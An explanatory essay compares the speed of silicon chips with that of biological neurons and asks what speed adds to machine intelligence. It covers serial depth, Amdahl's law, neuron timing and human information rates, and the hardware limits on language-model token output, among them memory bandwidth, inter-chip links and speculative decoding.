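# The speed advantage of silicon over biological neurons and what it adds to machine intelligence

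## What it means for a machine to think faster than a brain

Computers and brains both work by passing signals through very large numbers of small components, but a computer's components are far faster. A transistor, the electrical switch used in chips, can flip billions of times per second, while a neuron, the brain's signalling cell, rarely fires more than a few hundred times per second. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore concluded that once a machine can think by methods as good as a person's, it could do the same thinking in much less time.

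*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), presents silicon's speed advantage as a point about what physics permits. It adds that computers outrun people only after somebody has worked out how to make them perform the right sort of computation. A pocket calculator meets that condition for arithmetic. For anything closer to human thought, the speed advantage depends largely on how many steps must wait for earlier ones to finish.

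### Serial and parallel work

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) separates "wide" problems, which extra processors speed up, from "deep" ones, which they do not, even when both need the same total amount of computation. Its example is Sudoku, in which a player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that each number from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, column and box. Many of the blanks in an easy puzzle can be worked out independently, so several people could share the grid and finish sooner. In a hard puzzle the blanks depend on one another, and a helper has to wait until the previous number is in place.

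The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Serial speed is the number of such steps that a system completes per second. Adding workers does not change serial speed. A faster worker finishes a puzzle sooner whether or not the puzzle can be split among several workers.

Few tasks need as many steps as they first seem to. Liu and colleagues concede that a problem with no general shortcut may still have shortcuts in many particular cases, and that an approximate answer that is good enough to use may take far fewer steps than an exact one.

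Most real tasks mix serial and parallel work, and Amdahl's law gives the speed-up that extra processors can provide. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a task, they finish it 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one processor would. If nine tenths of the work can be shared, a thousand processors give a speed-up of about 9.9, and no number of processors can give more than 10. Sotala (2012) argues in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that because computers have lately gained power mostly by adding parallel units, a machine with thousands of times more computing power than a brain might think only modestly faster. The extra power could still let the machine take more things into account at once.

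### How a language model spends its time

Latency is the delay between starting a step and having its result. Throughput is the total work a system completes per second, including work done in parallel. When each step needs the result of the one before, latency limits how quickly the sequence can finish.

Chips also have a clock rate, the number of cycles per second a processor uses to keep its circuits in step. One cycle is too short for any useful piece of a neural network's work, so the clock rate is not the speed of a computer's thought, though people often treat it that way. Ege Erdil noted in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that on the A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, just reading from the nearest small memory takes about 30 cycles.

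For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the token is a more useful unit. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average at about three quarters of an English word. An ordinary model writes a token by running its input through a stack of layers, each of which needs the output of the layer before. Each run, called a forward pass, produces one new token, and the next pass cannot begin until that token exists. A thousand-token answer therefore takes a thousand passes in a row, and the latency of a single pass determines the output speed, which is the number of tokens per second that one user receives.

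A chip can serve many users in the same pass. According to *GPU-to-Grid* (2026), token throughput equals the number of requests in the batch divided by the delay between tokens. Suppose a chip serves 100 people and takes 20 milliseconds to produce each person's next token. Each person gets 50 tokens per second, and the chip produces 5,000. If the operator enlarges the batch to 400 people and the delay rises to 40 milliseconds, the chip produces 10,000 tokens per second, but each person gets only 25. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out that a provider may choose slower tokens to serve a model more cheaply. Throughput alone is therefore a poor measure of how fast a model thinks, and *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) defines tokens per second per user and throughput per chip as separate measures.

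Some newer models produce more than one token per pass. DiffusionGemma, an experimental model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and corrects the whole block over about 12 passes on average. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) reports roughly 20 tokens per pass and 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Each pass takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the model performs somewhat worse than the conventional model from which Google DeepMind built it. Because it generates 256 tokens in about 12 dependent passes, where an ordinary model would need 256, its high output speed need not mean an equally high serial speed.

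Before answering, many models also write tokens that the user never sees, in which they work through the problem. OpenAI calls these reasoning tokens. They are one form of test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while it works on a problem. If a model writes 10,000 reasoning tokens at 100 tokens per second, the user waits 100 seconds for the reply to begin, even if the reply is short.

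### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The usual name for a faster mind, "speed superintelligence", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical program that reproduces a human brain in detail, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The physical world would seem almost still to the emulation, and a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

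Bostrom described two other forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Firms and scientific communities are weak examples. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by roughly the margin between people and chimpanzees.

Making a mind faster does not by itself improve the quality of its thinking. Chimpanzees lack complex structured language, and they would still lack it if their brains ran a thousand times faster. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), Gwern Branwen likewise distinguishes "super-fast-intelligence" from "super-smart-intelligence", and argues that AI systems could become much faster than people even if they never become much more intelligent.

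Speed is easy to confuse with numbers, since ten workers have the same throughput as one worker going ten times as fast. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the two using the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at the same time would find it only a little sooner than one.

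Members of a team also have to coordinate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, Frederick Brooks worked out that if every worker must coordinate with every other, the effort grows as *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Three workers make 3 pairs and ten make 45. Grace inferred that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable collective can, at least as well. Groups bring a variety of knowledge and approaches, though Grace thinks a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

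Comparing a tenfold speedup with ten copies is fair only if the two are equally easy to obtain. On current chips, copies are easier because an operator can run more of them on the same hardware by increasing the batch size, although each copy then runs more slowly.

Forecasts of advanced AI often combine the three forms. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of copies of a very able model each work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reported that a second Amodei essay also described millions of instances running at superhuman speed. Because such forecasts change all three forms at once, they cannot show how much of the outcome is due to speed.

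### Parts, thoughts and results

A machine's speed can mean how fast its parts are, how fast it completes a whole thought, or how fast useful results arrive. Writers often use evidence about one of these to draw conclusions about another.

The time a thought takes is roughly the number of steps that must happen in sequence multiplied by the time each one takes. A machine may need more of these steps than a brain does, so the speed of its parts alone does not determine how fast it thinks. If its steps are a million times faster than a brain's but it needs a thousand times as many in sequence, it thinks a thousand times faster. If it needs a million times as many, it has no advantage. Erdil complained that people overlook this when they compare a chip's clock rate with the firing rate of neurons and conclude that AI thinks many orders of magnitude faster, without asking how many clock cycles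 each step of a model's work takes.

A system's response speed depends partly on its thinking strategy and partly on things like its hardware and network. For this reason, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with human cognition, treats speed separately from the cognitive abilities on its list. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does count speed as an ability, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 read and wrote text quickly but often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

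Thinking may be only one part of getting a result, so speeding it up may shorten the whole task by much less. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, a speedup of 2.5 times. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, with faster travel in place of extra processors. In biology, the steps that faster thinking doesn't shorten can be very long. Amodei notes that researchers wait days or weeks for cells to grow, with no obvious way to hurry them.

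But the shopping example assumes that the errands stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a fast thinker would change them by finding the answer in existing data, designing a quicker test, or running many rough tests side by side. How far such substitution can go depends on the particular science and can't be determined from the speed of a chip.

### An early lead or a lasting driver

Does speed give machines an early lead only, or does it keep driving progress?

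Suppose machines with human-level methods take over research and think 100 times faster than the people they replace. The gain may come only once, as they quickly finish work that had been waiting for someone to think it through. After that, progress moves at the pace of experiments and factories, or slows because the remaining problems are harder. Alternatively, the machines may use some of their extra thinking to build better machines, which then do the same. In the narrowest version of this idea, the speed explosion, faster computers design still faster computers at ever shorter intervals. A broader version follows from Bostrom's view that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time create the others, so a mind whose only advantage is speed could still do the research that leads to a smarter one.

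A one-off gain in speed can produce a growing lead. Sotala calculated that a mind 10% faster than an equally able rival gains more than a month of thinking time each year, which puts it a full year ahead after ten years. As long as thinking is the bottleneck, a fixed speed-up keeps the rate of progress higher. Progress accelerates only if something feeds back to improve the speed or quality of the thinking.

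If faster thinking gives a one-time gain, research output should jump when AI takes over the thinking and then level off. Laboratories and chip factories would then limit the pace of progress, so forecasters would do best to watch them. Slower competitors and governments would have some time to adjust after the jump. If speed keeps driving progress, each advance should come sooner than the last. Measurements from the early years would then understate later progress, and any adjustment would have to come before the acceleration.

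*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) judges it more likely than not that AI will bring a century of technological progress within a decade, even allowing for delays from physical experiments. Its simple model ties that outcome to a roughly thousandfold increase in AI research effort. That increase could come from more AI researchers as well as faster ones, so the estimate doesn't show how much speed contributes. Amodei expects intelligence to run into bottlenecks nearly everywhere at first and only gradually find ways around them, rather than produce an early burst of progress followed by a plateau. He expects some limits, such as the laws of physics, to remain permanently.

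## How fast neurons work and how fast people think

A neuron usually takes between one and a few tens of milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to respond to its inputs and pass a signal on. A person takes about half a second to name a picture and a quarter of a second to read a word. At these speeds, a quick thought can contain only a limited number of steps in a row.

### One signal from cell to cell

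Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses. Each arriving signal slightly changes the voltage across the receiving cell's membrane, and the change then fades. The membrane time constant, τ, is the time it takes for the change to fade to about 37% of its initial size. After 3τ, about 5% remains. In 25 cells from the motor cortex of macaque monkeys, *In vitro characterization of intrinsic properties and local synaptic inputs* found an average τ of 15 milliseconds. Two inputs that arrive a few milliseconds apart therefore add up, while two that arrive 50 milliseconds apart hardly do. τ varies considerably between cell types. *DC-shifts in amplitude in-field generated by an oscillatory interference model* cites values of 5 to 15 milliseconds for one cell type in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, and 34 to 66 milliseconds for another.

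The time constant equals the membrane's capacitance divided by its leak conductance. *Different resting membrane potentials in posterior parietal cortex and prefrontal cortex*, a modelling study, uses 0.5 nanofarads and 25 nanosiemens for pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, which gives 20 milliseconds. The model cell rests at −70 millivolts and fires when it reaches −50. With these values, a steady current that would eventually raise the voltage by 25 millivolts takes 32 milliseconds to make the cell fire, and a current twice as strong takes 10. A neuron therefore responds much sooner when many inputs arrive together, so the time constant is not a fixed delay.

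At the threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. It cannot fire again until its refractory period is over. The same model uses refractory periods of 2 milliseconds for pyramidal cells and 1 millisecond for interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours. Those periods would cap firing at 500 and 1,000 spikes per second, respectively. Real neurons usually fire far more slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how quickly people take in and use information, puts the average in the mammalian cortex at a few spikes per second. Particularly strong stimulation can drive the eye's output cells to an average of about 50 spikes per second.

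The spike then travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre. Thin axons without insulation are slow. *Genesis of interictal spikes in the CA1*, a model of part of the hippocampus, assumes 0.1 metres per second for interneurons, so a spike takes 10 milliseconds to travel one millimetre. Thick axons insulated with myelin, a fatty sheath, carry spikes at many metres per second, and the fastest nerves in the body reach about 100 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, a spike crosses 10 centimetres of brain in 10 milliseconds.

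Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms kept similar frequencies, even though signals in a larger brain have farther to travel. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) recounts an argument by the neuroscientists Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer that a small number of very thick, fast axons may make up for the added distance.

When the spike reaches the synapse, it releases a chemical that acts on the next cell. According to *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling*, this takes 0.15 to 0.5 milliseconds in mammals at body temperature. In that study, the time from one neuron's spike to the spike of the neuron coupled to it averaged 1.4 milliseconds at 36 °C. A cell takes longer if it has to wait for more inputs or for signals from farther away, and 10 milliseconds is a reasonable round figure for one step.

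### The hundred-step rule

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this timing to constrain theories of the mind in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). If each step takes about 10 milliseconds, a judgement made in one second can use only about 100 steps in a row. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987), Feldman, Fanty and colleagues also arrived at about 100 steps, since people can name a picture or decide whether a sound is an English noun in about half a second, and a neuron's basic computing time is a few milliseconds. The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

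The rule sets only a rough limit on how many steps can happen in sequence. Steps of 1.4 milliseconds would allow about 350 in half a second, while steps of 15 milliseconds would allow about 33. Some of the half second is also spent moving the mouth or hand. Longer thinking can involve far more sequential steps, since an hour has room for 360,000 steps of 10 milliseconds.

Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot provided a good test of the rule in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996). They showed 15 people photographs that were new to them, each for 20 milliseconds. Half contained an animal. The participants held down a button and let go if they saw one. They were right about 94% of the time, and their median reaction time was about 445 milliseconds.

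That time includes moving the finger, so the team also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The average recording for animal pictures began to differ clearly from the average for other pictures about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

At 10 milliseconds a step, 150 milliseconds is enough for about 15 steps. Signals have to pass through roughly ten stages of neurons between the eye and the areas that recognise objects, which leaves about 15 milliseconds for each stage. Even a neuron firing 100 times a second would produce only one or two spikes in that time. The brain therefore can't rely on each neuron to send a long, detailed signal before the next stage starts work.

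Brain activity first differed at 150 milliseconds, but that difference might at first have reflected a simpler feature, such as colour or texture, rather than recognition. The button presses give a separate upper limit on recognition time, because on a typical trial the participants had recognised the animal and moved a finger within about 45 steps.

### Many things at once

The brain can manage with so few steps because it does so much work in each one. Zheng and Meister describe how the retina sends about a million signals at once to the brain, where the primary visual cortex analyses them in some 10,000 modules. Each module has about 100,000 neurons and handles its own small patch of the scene. One neuron can also connect to thousands of others, whereas an output on a conventional chip rarely fed as many as six when Feldman and colleagues wrote.

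Feldman and colleagues show how parallel processing shortens a computation with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can be seen in either of two orientations. Their model has 26 units and 138 links. Some units represent the orientation of a corner, others represent which of two corners is nearer, and two represent the cube as a whole. Units that fit the same orientation excite each other, and units that conflict inhibit each other. Every unit keeps adding up its inputs and adjusting its activity until the network settles on one consistent view. A serial program would have to check the parts against one another in turn.

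The model's designers set its links in advance to store the geometry of a cube, so the model does not work it out each time. Practice can do something similar in people, replacing many steps of reasoning with a stored pattern. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a review of what language does for people and machines, note that chess masters remember positions as familiar groups of pieces, which novices lack. Jiang gives the example of a skilled Rubik's cube solver, who chooses a learned sequence of turns and then carries it out without planning each finger movement.

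But the brain can't replace every long series of steps with many neurons working at once. The retina has more than a million output cells, so a method that needed a separate neuron for every pair of them would need about a trillion neurons, ten times as many as Feldman and colleagues estimated for the whole brain. Methods that need fewer neurons may have to take more steps.

Energy use helps explain why evolution produced many slow parts rather than fewer fast ones. Xie and Alanwar report that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation, and that an axon's volume and energy use rise with the square of its transmission rate. If one axon carrying *R* signals per second uses energy at a rate of *cR*², then *n* axons that split those signals equally use *n* × *c*(*R*/*n*)², or *cR*²/*n*. Ten slow axons can thus carry as many signals as one fast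 axon with a tenth of the energy.

Muscles may also help explain why neurons are slow. Jiang describes Buzsáki's suggestion that the body determines the brain's timing. The proteins that make muscles contract have much the same basic properties in all mammals, so commands to move must arrive within similar windows of time whatever the size of the brain. This explanation is more speculative than the one based on energy. Both attribute the slowness of neurons to an animal's need to feed and move its body, and neither implies that thinking has to be slow in a system with different needs.

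### Reading, speaking and typing

People read non-fiction silently at about 238 words per minute, according to Xie and Alanwar. That is about four words per second, or a little over five of the tokens that language models use. Zheng and Meister cite a recommended rate of 160 words per minute for narrating an instructional talk, or about three and a half tokens per second.

Typing is slower for most people. The New York Times (2024) reported on a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, who typed 51 words per minute on average. Only a small fraction reached 120.

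Reading can go faster at a price. Zheng and Meister put skimming at up to 700 words per minute, but comprehension suffers.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister converted the speeds of many activities into bits per second so that they could compare words per minute with moves in a game or cards in a memory contest. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

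Their method starts with a task, because the task determines which differences in behaviour count. For a typist, hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key slightly harder does not. They then calculate how much uncertainty the person's correct actions remove each second. This information is *I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*), where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the person's next actions and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the task and everything that has happened so far. If the person makes no mistakes, *H*(*A*|*C*) is zero.

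An expert who types 120 words per minute, at five characters per word, makes 10 keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that in the next second the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters, which is roughly 2 to the power of 10.

Zheng and Meister found similar rates in very different activities:

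| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | Number of possible lights and reaction time | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | Possible placements, at 3 to 4 pieces per second | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 characters per second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
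| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | Speech rate and information per syllable | 39 |

The figures span almost a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the higher values look like overestimates. At 238 words per minute and one bit per character, reading comes to about 20 bits per second, well below the table's range for reading.

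Taking context into account lowers the figure for speech even further. A listener can predict much of what comes next in a conversation, so each word carries less new information than it would alone. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word of a conversation was, given the words before it, and estimated a rate of about 13 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also get 13 bits per second from the 160-word narration rate. The conversation study treats its figure as an upper bound on the average, because people can also use gestures and other cues that the model did not have. Some seconds of speech still carry much more information than others.

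In reaction-time experiments, how fast people process information depends on the task. In the light-and-key experiments, people handled about 5 bits per second. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to a sequence of stimuli, and each extra bit of information added 32 milliseconds to their reaction time. That corresponds to about 30 bits per second, though it leaves out the fixed part of each reaction time.

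### The bottleneck and its critics

The senses take in information much faster than any of these rates. Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. They also estimate that a spike carries about 2 bits, so a single cortical neuron firing a few times a second transmits information at roughly the same rate as a person's behaviour.

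Much of the contrast comes from the difference between parallel and serial processing. The eye handles a whole scene at once, but people given two tasks have to delay the second while they deal with the first. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister have no settled explanation for why thought is serial, but a shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the reason. One realistic model of a decision-making circuit has 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex.

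The main published objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. In a comment that Xie and Alanwar describe, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They say controlling movement occupies most of the cells in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person processes. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

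Zheng and Meister do address one kind of unconscious processing. They consider kittens that grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of 180. Even if the kittens' brains learned this perfectly, they gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This reply covers how much the brain learns from what it sees, but not the point about movement, where the nervous system has to make many fine corrections every second.

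Jiang's reading of the estimate largely reconciles the two sides. Turning a face of a Rubik's cube involves grip, balance, touch and the coordination of many muscles, but the measure includes only the choice of which face to turn. On this reading, ten bits per second is the rate at which people make high-level choices, while the body and the lower levels of the nervous system handle the details. Xie and Alanwar likewise apply the figure only to language, reading and deliberate choice.

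People may still think faster than they can act. Jiang considers this an open question because all existing measurements rely on behaviour. The blindfolded cube solvers provide some evidence against a large difference. They spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it. If their fingers were much slower than their thinking, turning would take much longer than inspecting.

A rate in bits is also a poor measure of how much work went into a choice. A mathematician who thinks for an hour and then correctly answers "yes" has produced one bit in 3,600 seconds, though the thinking may have taken hundreds of thousands of successive neural steps.

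## What sets the speed of a neural network on a chip

A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to its inputs, while a modern chip completes a clock cycle in less than a billionth of a second. Yet a language model may need many millions of cycles to write one token, because the chip spends most of them fetching numbers from memory, starting and stopping small programs, or waiting for other chips. Engineers have found ways to shorten each of these delays. By late 2026 the fastest services wrote hundreds of tokens per second with large models and thousands with small ones, although the standard versions of some leading models still wrote about 50.

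### From a clock cycle to a token

Transistors on a chip form circuits that add and multiply numbers. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* discusses Nvidia's A100, a chip that runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second. At that speed, a cycle lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Fetching the numbers takes far longer. Reading from the nearest small memory takes about 30 cycles, or 21 nanoseconds, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350 cycles, or up to about 250 nanoseconds.

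Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored values called weights, and adds up the products to make a new list. If both lists have 10,000 numbers, the layer needs 100 million weights, one for each pair. The chip can do many of these multiplications at once, but the next layer has to wait for the finished sums. According to Erdil, even the smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 chip takes about 4.5 microseconds, because memory delays add up and each operation takes time to set up. One that uses the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds.

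A typical large model of early 2024 had about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that had to happen in order. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model could generate at most 50 tokens per second for one user. The chip's clock completes about 28 million cycles in that time.

That ceiling depended on how companies chose to run their models. If an operator gives up efficiency, 200 multiplications at 4.5 microseconds each take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. An A100 could not have reached that speed with a large model, because it would also have had to read the weights from slower memory. Erdil's calculation also assumed that each multiplication runs on a single chip as a separate operation, and that a forward pass yields one token. Later systems have departed from each of these assumptions.

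### Fetching the weights

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips such as the A100 that do many calculations in parallel. A large model's weights do not fit in the small memories beside a GPU's circuits, so the GPU keeps them in separate memory chips and reads them again for every token. If the GPU reads *W* bytes per token and the memory's bandwidth, the rate at which it delivers data, is *B* bytes per second, each token takes at least *W*/*B* seconds.

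In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) apply this to GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can read 64 trillion bytes per second, and GLM-5 needs about 21 billion bytes per token. Reading them takes a third of a millisecond, so bandwidth alone would allow about 3,000 tokens per second.

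GLM-5 reads so little because of two common techniques. In this example, it stores each weight in 4 bits, half the usual 8. It also has a mixture-of-experts design, in which layers contain many alternative groups of weights, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. Such a model can grow very large without reading much more per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another mixture-of-experts model, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

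In practice, GPUs generate far fewer than 3,000 tokens per second on GLM-5. Serving software usually runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. The GPU pauses between kernels, and each kernel writes its intermediate results to memory for the next to read. The pauses hardly matter when a token takes 20 milliseconds, but they take up most of the time when a token takes less than one millisecond. Memory also has latency, the wait before the first byte arrives. Shan and colleagues report that each generation of GPUs has brought two to three times the bandwidth but no improvement in latency.

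A serving program called TileRT removes many of the pauses. It turns the whole model into one kernel that stays on the GPU, where some circuits fetch the next weights while others are still calculating. TileRT generated 494 tokens per second for a single user when running GLM-5.1 with 8-bit weights on eight B200s. The best conventional result at the same precision was 136, and the limit set by bandwidth was about 1,500. Xiaomi uses TileRT for a model with a trillion weights, for which gmagazine reported more than 1,000 tokens per second. However, engineers have to tailor the kernel to each model, and a change in the model's design can undo much of their work.

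Another remedy is to put enough memory beside the circuits to hold the weights. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, which leaves room for 44 gigabytes of fast memory. Its CS-3 system, which is built around one of these chips, can read 21 quadrillion bytes per second. At that rate, reading the 21 billion bytes that GLM-5 needs for a token would take about a microsecond. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, puts Cerebras's memory bandwidth at 5,400 times that of a typical Nvidia GB300 GPU.

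Output speed rises by much less than memory bandwidth. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) point out in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that Cerebras claims its newer system, the CS-4, has about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin chip but at most 30 times the output speed of GPU systems. Part of the difference arises because GPU services divide the memory reads among several chips. The rest comes from steps that faster memory does not shorten.

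A chipmaker can go further and build the weights into the circuits, though running a different model then requires a new chip. The start-up Taalas built in the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion of them. In February 2026 the programmer Willison reported the chip's speed as 17,000 tokens per second, or 59 microseconds per token, in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, his running notes on fast models. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each layer takes less than 2 microseconds, under half of Erdil's minimum for a single multiplication on an A100. But the model was 19 months old when the chip came out, and Taalas had compressed its weights to between 3 and 6 bits.

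### Moving results between chips

Even a wafer is too small for the largest models. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, explains how Cerebras would divide up Kimi K3, a Chinese model with about 3 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.5 trillion bytes, or about 16 gigabytes for each of the 93 layers. Of these layers, 24 store a record of every earlier token in each user's conversation, so each gets its own wafer, with the spare memory reserved for the records. The other 69 keep no such record and can share wafers in pairs, so the whole model needs 24 + 35 = 59 wafers.

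The weights stay where they are, and only the results of each stage travel to the next wafer. Each hop takes about 2 microseconds. A token needs 58 hops to get through the model and one more to return to the first wafer, for a total of about 118 microseconds. Even if the calculations took no time, the hops would limit the model to about 8,500 tokens per second. Cerebras says that it runs models of this size at 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second. If each pass yields one token, the hops account for roughly an eighth of the delay at 1,000 tokens per second and a quarter at 2,000.

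Smaller models need fewer hops. Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, runs on about 20 Cerebras systems, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*.

While one wafer works on a user's token, the others can work on tokens from other users. Keeping this pipeline full raises throughput, but each token still has to pass through every wafer, so no single user gets an answer sooner.

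Splitting one layer across several chips (tensor parallelism) makes each token arrive sooner. The chips calculate parts of the same multiplication at the same time and then combine their results. If the multiplication takes *t* microseconds on one chip and combining the results takes *c*, then *n* chips need about *t*/*n* + *c*. With *t* = 100 and *c* = 5, 20 chips finish in 10 microseconds and 100 chips in 6, but adding more chips can't bring the time below the 5 microseconds needed to combine the results.

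The time it takes to combine results therefore limits this method. Nvidia divides the time for each transfer into the wait before the first bit moves and the time to send the data. When a system serves only a few users at once, the messages are small and the wait can take up most of the transfer time. In many networks, the wait comes from sending requests and confirmations and deciding which chip may use a link.

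Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 small chips with a total of 128 gigabytes of fast memory, avoids this negotiation. Before the model starts, a program called a compiler plans the clock cycle on which each piece of data will leave and arrive. The chips also send each 320-byte piece of a result as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the whole multiplication to finish. In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on this system with Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens. The speed was almost the same with a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

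Cerebras's network is slower than that. Xie and colleagues report that messages between wafers used to take 5 microseconds and now take 3 through the company's switches or 2 over direct links. Sending a token to experts on other wafers and back in every layer would add too many of these delays, so Cerebras keeps all of a layer's experts on one wafer.

### Several tokens from one pass

A model ordinarily writes one token per pass, but it can check several in one pass. It can process the tokens of a prompt together because they are all available from the start. Speculative decoding uses the same ability for writing. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the draft in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own.

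The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's tokens. If the small model drafts *k* tokens and the large model accepts each independently with probability *a*, a pass yields on average (1 − *a*^(*k*+1))/(1 − *a*) tokens. With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is about 3.4. At 50% it is only 1.9, and drafting takes time. The gain is therefore larger for predictable text. The method need not lower quality, because the large model can reject any drafted token.

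In speculative decoding, the model that drafts tokens and the large model that checks them can run on different hardware. Nvidia describes one arrangement in which a Groq 3 LPX rack runs the draft model and a rack of GPUs runs the large one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes with an optional module for speculative decoding.

Diffusion models such as DiffusionGemma correct a whole block of tokens at once and don't need the small model. According to an explanation that Willison quotes, they extend an older training exercise in which a model fills in words missing from a sentence. A diffusion model learns to do this with more and more of the text missing, until it can start with every word missing. If it fills in a tenth of the tokens on each pass, the text is complete after ten passes. An early Google model of this kind, Gemini Diffusion, wrote 857 tokens per second when Willison tried it in May 2025.

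A model that chooses many tokens in the same pass can't base each choice on the others, so the tokens may not fit together. More passes give it more chances to make them consistent, but take longer.

### Output speeds in 2026

The standard versions of large models still generate text at about the speed Erdil calculated. Vercel, a company that passes requests on to AI providers, reported on its page *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 that the OpenAI flagship generated 47 tokens per second after a 3.4-second wait for the first token.

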